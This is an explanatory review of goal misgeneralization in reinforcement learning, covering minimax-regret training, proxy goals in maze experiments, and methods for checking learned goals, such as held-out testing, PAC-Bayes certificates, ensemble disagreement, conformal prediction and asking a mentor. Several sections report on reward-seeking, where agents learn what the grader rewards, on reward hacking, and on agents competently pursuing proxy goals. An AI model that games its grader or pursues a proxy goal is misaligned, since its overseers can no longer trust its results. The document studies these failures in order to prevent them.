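Minimax-regret training removes the dependence on α by looking for the policy whose highest regret, over all distributions of contexts, is as low as possible. If the agent sees the context, some policy has zero regret in every context, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε under every distribution. By Theorem 2, it stays within ε of optimal in deployment, however the mix of contexts changes. The bound also holds in each individual context, because a distribution can consist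 of a single context. So if each misbinding adds more than ε of regret, the policy never misbinds, whereas a limit of 0.02 on average regret still allowed misbinding in 4% of contexts when Δ was 0.5.

The theorem assumes that developers can train in distinguishing contexts and that the reward there is correct. It also depends on using regret instead of return. If an adversary picks the contexts with the lowest return, it may settle on those where no policy can earn much, and the agent can still learn the proxy.

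The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse explores a maze:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** the mouse should find cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is going to that corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests usually outnumber keys, so collecting every key is sensible. In distinguishing mazes there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal keeps gathering keys it can't use.

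The standard method, domain randomization, drew training mazes from a fixed distribution. The values of α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison. Two other methods approximated minimax regret by storing mazes in which the current policy seemed to have high regret. PLR⊥ could only replay mazes it had already sampled, while ACCEL also made small edits to them. After training, every agent was tested on 256 distinguishing mazes.

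With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the mouse still did well in ordinary mazes and pursued the proxy competently in distinguishing ones, so it lacked the right goal, not skill. The earlier *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that 2% was enough in a version of CoinRun but did not try smaller positive shares. The necessary share evidently depends on the task, and no theorem here predicts it.

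Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the right goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. When given the exact best return for each maze, ACCEL did so in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Developers seldom have that information, so a more realistic version estimated each maze's best return from the highest return the agent had achieved there. This version did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the version underestimated the regret in the mazes that mattered.

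The methods also struggled to find distinguishing mazes that the training distribution rarely produced. ACCEL could succeed even at α = 0, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. For the delivery robot, this would mean generating new cards and pairing each with the correct room, which requires someone who knows the correct rooms.

### What fills the gap when training leaves the goal open

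*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goals agents adopt when several fit their reward. The agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Going to red things and going to crosses earn the same return in that task. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal or on two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

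The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference in scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than color.

Training history also mattered. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model that tracks a few variables during training. The return in the last stage of training would not have been enough to make these predictions,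 because it does not record what the agent valued earlier.

### Does more varied training help?

More varied training should rule out more proxy goals, because it rules out any proxy that doesn't lead to reward in every kind of context. If the cheese can be anywhere, going to the corner no longer reliably gets reward. On this view, enough diversity leaves only the intended goal.

An agent could also do well in every context by working out what the grading process rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the reward is correct in every training context, a capable reward-seeker has no regret in any of them. Neither a bound on average regret nor minimax-regret training can then distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal.

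Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and verifies it empirically across several training pipelines and models.

A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an action shows the trait, let T_t be the average of s at training step t, and let ω_t be the factor by which the next update multiplies an action's probability. Then

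T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

A trait becomes more common whenever training favors the actions that show it, whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it. Suppose half of an agent's actions show the trait, and an update makes each of them 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance between showing the trait and the relative change in an action's probability is 0.05, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 55%.

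*Physics of RL*, a blog post, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to each environment. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more the agent uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, adding environments makes it more likely to become the dominant approach. With enough diversity, this can happen even if the agent very rarely seeks reward at first.

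The post treats this as a hypothesis and calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task through a specific skill does nothing to improve performance through reward-seeking. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking depends on the specific skills anyway, learning it as well may not be worthwhile. The commenter also noted that other abilities, such as arithmetic, carry over to many tasks without being reward-seeking.

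The intended goal may carry over to new environments as well as reward-seeking does. "Take the parcel to the room on the card" applies in every building, but the toy model includes only skills tied to particular environments as alternatives to reward-seeking. If reward-seeking and the intended goal fit the training data equally well, a Bayesian learner would not shift toward reward-seeking. The predicted shift has to come from how quickly and widely each strategy improves. In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the outcome likewise depends on both selection during training and which patterns of thought were likely beforehand.

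Direct measurements of reward-seeking have given mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. In a replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Both studies varied the amount of training, not its diversity, so neither directly tests the post's hypothesis.

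The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from OpenAI researchers, who rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a small share of this training improved results on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. The traits also held up better than those of the baseline model under hostile prompts and harmful further training.

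These results show that rewarding good behavior in some contexts can improve it in quite different ones. They don't show why the model behaves well, since a model that had learned what graders like could also do better on many benchmarks. But we would expect such wide transfer if training had strengthened a general disposition to behave well, and it is evidence against the claim that only reward-seeking transfers well.

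The two views differ largely on whether the reward can be trusted. A new context with a correct reward can rule out a proxy and never counts against the intended goal, but one with a faulty reward does. For example, if a faulty sensor in one training building rewards the robot for knocking at the nearest door, a robot that delivers every parcel correctly loses return there, while a reward-seeker that notices the fault does not. Diversity therefore helps the intended goal most when developers can keep the reward accurate as they add contexts.

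### When nothing reveals the right goal

However diverse the training, some uncertainty about the goal may remain. The epistemic POMDP describes how an agent should act under that uncertainty. Suppose the candidate environments have the same starting states and dynamics and differ only in reward, and the agent does not observe its reward during the test. In the construction by Ghosh and colleagues, the agent can learn which environment it is in only from the transitions it observes. Those transitions are equally likely in every candidate environment, so the agent's belief about the goal never changes during the episode.

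The problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP, which follows from the definitions in a few lines. Any policy π, with or without memory, produces the same distribution of trajectories in every candidate environment, because neither the dynamics nor the agent's observations depend on M. Its return in the epistemic POMDP is therefore

Σ_M P(M | D) × E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r_M(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r̄(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r̄(s, a) = Σ_M P(M | D) × r_M(s, a) is the posterior-average reward. The right-hand side is the return in an ordinary MDP with reward r̄, so some memoryless policy without any randomness is optimal.

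The reduction has not applied to the delivery robot so far, because someone takes the parcel at the correct door and the episode ends. That event is part of the dynamics and reveals the goal. If the robot instead leaves the parcel in a locker outside a room and gets no reaction, the reduction applies, and memory no longer helps it find the right room. The robot could still hedge by leaving copies of a notice at two possible rooms, as long as the reward it expects at the second room exceeds the penalty for the extra trip.

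Suppose goal A is the right one with probability 0.6 and goal B with probability 0.4. The robot earns 1 for pursuing the right goal and 0 for pursuing the wrong one. A safe option, such as leaving the parcel at the front desk, earns 0.7 under either goal. If the robot asks the clerk, it loses 0.1 but learns for certain which goal is right.

| Choice | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Pursue A | 0.6 |
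| Take the safe option | 0.7 |
| Ask, then pursue the right goal | 0.9 |

If the robot can't ask, it should take the safe option, although this is optimal under neither goal. Asking is better because the answer depends on which goal is right, so the robot can tell the candidate goals apart and the reduction no longer applies. Asking remains the best choice as long as the penalty for it is less than 0.3. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot should ask unless it is more than 90% sure of one goal.

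The robot needs to be even more certain before acting if pursuing the wrong goal does harm. If the wrong goal earned −1 instead of 0, pursuing A would be worth only 0.2, and the robot should ask unless it is more than 95% sure of one goal. With a severe enough penalty, the robot should not act on the more likely goal even if it is 99% sure, as in Proposition B.1.

Like the robotic zookeeper that relied on its map, a delivery robot trained on familiar cards has no reason to learn to ask, because going straight to the right room earns 1 and asking earns only 0.9. It has zero regret on the training cards, but on a new card that doesn't settle whether the right room is A or B, it earns at most 0.6 on average.

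## How can a learned goal be checked before and during use in new contexts?

Training gives the delivery robot no reason to ask about cards it can't read, so its makers have to detect its mistakes some other way. Before selling the robot, they can test it in contexts it wasn't trained in. They can also add a check that makes it stop and call a person when it seems unsure.

### Testing on held-out contexts

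Suppose the makers draw n new contexts independently from the distribution they expect in use, and the robot misbinds none of them. If its true misbinding rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3/n. With no misbindings, 300 contexts give an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million contexts. If the robot misbinds one of the n contexts, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

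Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 7% for the same 300 contexts, because it allows for the larger chance variation of rates near one half. But even an error rate of 1% may be too high, because a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could misread 100 cards a day.

The return alone doesn't show whether the robot read its card correctly, so the testers also have to record which goal it pursued, for example by noting the first door where it knocks. If it gets stuck before its destination is clear, the cautious choice is to count the episode as a misbinding.

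Some contexts reveal much more about a learned goal than others. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent ignored the coin and kept heading right. In the original levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" call for the same behavior, so testing on more of those levels would not have exposed the mistake.

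Suppose the picture rule and the border rule disagree on one card in a thousand. A random test of 300 cards has a 74% chance of including no such card, in which case a robot that always follows the border would pass. If the makers test only cards on which the rules disagree, that robot will fail on the first card. A robot that passes 300 of these cards misreads at most about 1% of cards of this kind. This limit still holds if such cards become common, as long as the mix of cards within the group stays the same. However, the makers can run this test only for rival rules they have thought of.

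Reusing the test set weakens the limit. If the makers test 100 versions of the robot that each misread 1% of cards, about five will pass a 300-card test by luck. For the best of K versions fixed before the test, the union bound replaces 3/n with ln(20K)/n, which is 2.5% for K = 100 and n = 300. If the makers study the failures and retrain the robot to fix them, this correction is no longer valid, because the test cards have influenced the training, and they need a fresh sample.

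### Certificates for trained policies

PAC-Bayes bounds subtract a penalty from the training return, so they need no held-out contexts. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, computed these bounds as certificates for robot policies. Their training method chooses a probability distribution over policies by minimizing an upper bound on the failure rate, which balances training performance against distance from a distribution fixed in advance. Each certificate in the table holds with 99% confidence.

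| Task | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The same | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| The same vehicle, policy with 10 adjustable numbers | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
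| Real drone avoiding obstacles, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

These bounds are far from vacuous. For the vehicle with 50 candidate policies, the certificate is within two percentage points of the measured rate. The penalty also seemed to improve the grasping policy, which succeeded on 82% of new objects, compared with about 78% for the same network trained without the penalty.

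When fresh contexts are easy to obtain, though, a held-out test can certify a higher success rate. The grasping policy succeeded on 82% of 1,000 new objects, which by Hoeffding's inequality certifies a rate of 77% with the same confidence, compared with 70.6% from the 2,000 training objects. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same data for both training and certification. The drone's 20 flights alone would certify only about 72%, at the lower confidence of 95%. The drone's 88.6% certificate strictly applies only to the simulated environments, because it assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones.

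Majumdar and colleagues also give a version of the certificate for changed distributions. With 5,000 training environments, it certified a success rate of at least 80.3% when obstacles were larger on average than in training, and the measured rate was 91.8%. The designer must set a limit in advance on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. If a customer brings even one kind of card that could never occur in training, the divergence is infinite and the certificate no longer applies.

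These certificates concern collisions and successful grasps. An arm that reliably picked up the wrong object would count as successful if the cost depended only on whether it lifted something. But the theorem allows any cost between 0 and 1, so the delivery robot's makers could assign a cost of 1 to each misbinding and certify the misbinding rate directly.

### Disagreement and its blind spot

During use, nobody scores the robot's choice before it acts, so a check has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement among separately trained networks like those in LEEP's ensemble. Suppose the robot sets off only if every network chooses the same room. If at least one network reads the card correctly, the robot can't set off for the wrong room.

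The guarantee fails if all the networks make the same mistake. Suppose the makers train five networks on cards that fit both the picture rule and the border rule. If each network has an independent 10% chance of learning the border rule, all five will learn it once in 100,000 times. But if the network design favors color and raises that chance to 90%, all five will learn it 59% of the time. They will then agree on the wrong room for a red-bordered microscope, and the robot will set off without asking.

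Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, ran into this problem with a language model that chose a robot's next step. They built an ensemble by asking the model the same question with 20 randomly varied prompts, and used the share of answers for each option as that option's probability. In some scenarios the model never chose the right option, so the ensemble gave it a probability of zero.

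Ensemble members can also disagree when nothing is wrong, for example because there are many good ways to pick up a cup. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared a robot that called for help when its ensemble disagreed about movements with one that checked whether the predicted outcome matched the instruction. In two tasks with a real robot arm, people had to intervene for 16% and 26% of the time steps when the robot relied on disagreement, and for 6% and 5% when it checked predicted outcomes.

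A single network can provide a similar signal through dropout, which switches off random parts of it. The agent runs the network N times on the same observation and measures how much the resulting action probabilities pᵢ differ from their average p̄:

uncertainty = (1/N) × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal in PACT, an agent that combines a PPO policy with a small language model. When the uncertainty exceeds 0.1, slightly above its average on a separate set of contexts, the agent waits for the language model to finish a plan. PACT simulates the plan, checks it for safety and follows it to the end unless something unexpected happens. It can also switch to a finished plan when the uncertainty is below 0.1.

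PACT was tested on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The policy had been trained on 100 other maps.

| Agent | 6 × 6 grid | 6 × 6 grid, slippery | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| PPO policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| PPO with one-step advice when uncertain | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

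The method in the last row used the same language model to get only one action at a time and did no better than PPO alone. Most of PACT's gain therefore seems to come from checking and following whole plans, not from detecting uncertainty.

PACT has no formal guarantee. It needs a hand-written model of how moves work, and its prompts include the goal's location and the unsafe moves. The experiments therefore show that deliberation can help an agent reach a known goal, but they do not test whether it helps an agent identify the right goal. A policy that pursues the wrong goal with low uncertainty would not trigger a pause.

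### Novelty detection

Another approach is to look for unfamiliar observations. Trinh and colleagues let their CoinRun agent ask an expert for the next move whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. For the signal, they tried five measures of uncertainty about the first agent's actions. They also tried an anomaly detector, applied to either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it.

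Across 1,000 levels, every method did better than never asking for help. But asking at random moments did clearly better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. The agent was usually most uncertain at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, while random requests brought some help earlier.

To find out how much better a signal could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, which developers normally could not do. One used the screen image and triggered requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal representation and triggered requests less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), seemingly in response to ledges instead. Both greatly improved the agent's return, but the second result suggests that the agent's representation didn't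 include the coin. The agent had no need to represent the coin because running right had always been enough in training.

A delivery robot that learned the border rule may likewise ignore the picture. Its internal representation of a red-bordered card showing a microscope would then be the same as for any other red-bordered card, so no signal computed from that representation could reveal the difference. A detector that works on the camera image could pick up an unfamiliar picture, but it might also flag a new carpet. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, the image-based detector barely outperformed the uncertainty measures, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

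Examples of when a robot needed help can improve such signals. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained networks to predict the need for help from a robot model's uncertainty over time, and detailed labels gave the most reliable results. Such a detector still depends on the labeled failures resembling those that occur in use.

### Asking when several options remain

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable probabilities into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Ren and colleagues apply it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each a probability. KnowNo then decides whether to act or ask:

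1. In advance, collect 400 scenarios and label the right option in each.
2. Give each scenario a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
3. For a target of 85%, find the 341st lowest score, q.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option is left, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the other 400, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The score therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being among the lowest 341, in which case the set contains the right option.

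This 85% is an average over possible sets of calibration scenarios. A single set of 400, used repeatedly, can give lower coverage. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with that set, the user has to aim for about 89%.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM 2 model chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, also reached 87% but asked for help in 86% of scenarios.

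KnowNo assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. With PaLM 2, the robot completed 76% of the kitchen tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios. If pharmacy requests make up 10% of them, a robot could get every one wrong and still meet an 85% target. It would not ask for help with these requests if the model was so confident in a wrong option that the prediction set contained only that option.

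*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) reports such silent errors in a small test. A system with a conformal check received 60 ambiguous requests. It resolved 35, flagged 16 as uncertain and failed on the other nine, about a fifth of the 44 it did not flag.

Recent systems are designed to ask fewer and better questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets, so the robot needs help less often. Yuan and colleagues' method, UPS, also distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the robot can't do. It samples ten possible action sequences, predicts their outcomes and uses a vision-language model to compare descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. If one outcome remains in the set, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks what the person meant, and if only "none of the above"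 remains, it asks the person to demonstrate the task.

Checking predicted outcomes comes close to checking the goal itself, but the model can still assign a high probability to the wrong outcome. Suppose a person asks for a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. A model prompted directly for probabilities tends to favor that outcome without accounting for the possibility that the person may be left-handed. UPS therefore first prompts the model to list possible intentions and their probabilities. This reduced unnecessary questions while generally meeting the 85% target. The guarantee still requires accurate descriptions of the outcomes and recalibration whenever the robot's policy changes.

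Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, certify the success of the whole task, including the robot's movements. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do and requests an action from the expert if the prediction exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the robot with each candidate in held-out episodes and count failures. They accept a threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely with a true failure rate above the limit, and they correct for testing many candidates. With 50 candidates and a failure limit of 1%, accepting a threshold at 95% confidence would require 688 episodes without a failure, compared with 299 for a single candidate. They calibrate again with fresh episodes after each update to the robot's memory.

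R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings and missed the other by about one percentage point. With one robot model, asking the expert for help raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random gave only 65.5%, so the learned signal identified moments when help was useful. But the expert still made 49% of the decisions. The targets also ranged from only 35% to 80%, and certifying a misbinding rate near zero is much harder.

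### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

A calibrated robot may still make mistakes at the permitted rate, which is unacceptable if one mistake can cause irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define the agent's regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. They want both this regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

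Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe while rarely asking a mentor for help. Suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, and the right action in each one is independent of the others. A wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. An agent that has asked about few of the sections has to guess in the rest. Over a million steps it guesses wrong about 500,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, whereas a mentor who knows the right actions always avoids it.

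The positive result, Theorem 5.2, needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If an agent in situation x takes the mentor's action for another situation x', the added risk must be at most L × ‖x − x'‖, where L is a constant.

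The algorithm gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor and usually follows one of them. It asks for help at random moments, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

Regret and the number of requests both depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests for n = 1, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 requests for n = 10.

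*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn reward and can never start again. In one example, the agent must choose between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can't learn which is which until it has taken one. With a mentor, both the agent's average regret per step and its rate of asking approach zero. Regret is measured against the mentor's own return, so a mentor who misreads a card may pass the mistake on. An earlier result by Kosoy allows the agent to surpass a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one, but it assumes a finite number of states and of possible environments.

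For the delivery robot, local generalization is the difficult assumption to satisfy, because similar-looking pictures can correspond to different rooms. It is reasonable if the robot measures similarity by what the pictures show instead of by their pixels. But a robot that ignores the pictures would treat a red-bordered microscope the same as the red-bordered saucepans it has already asked about, and would go to the kitchen without asking.
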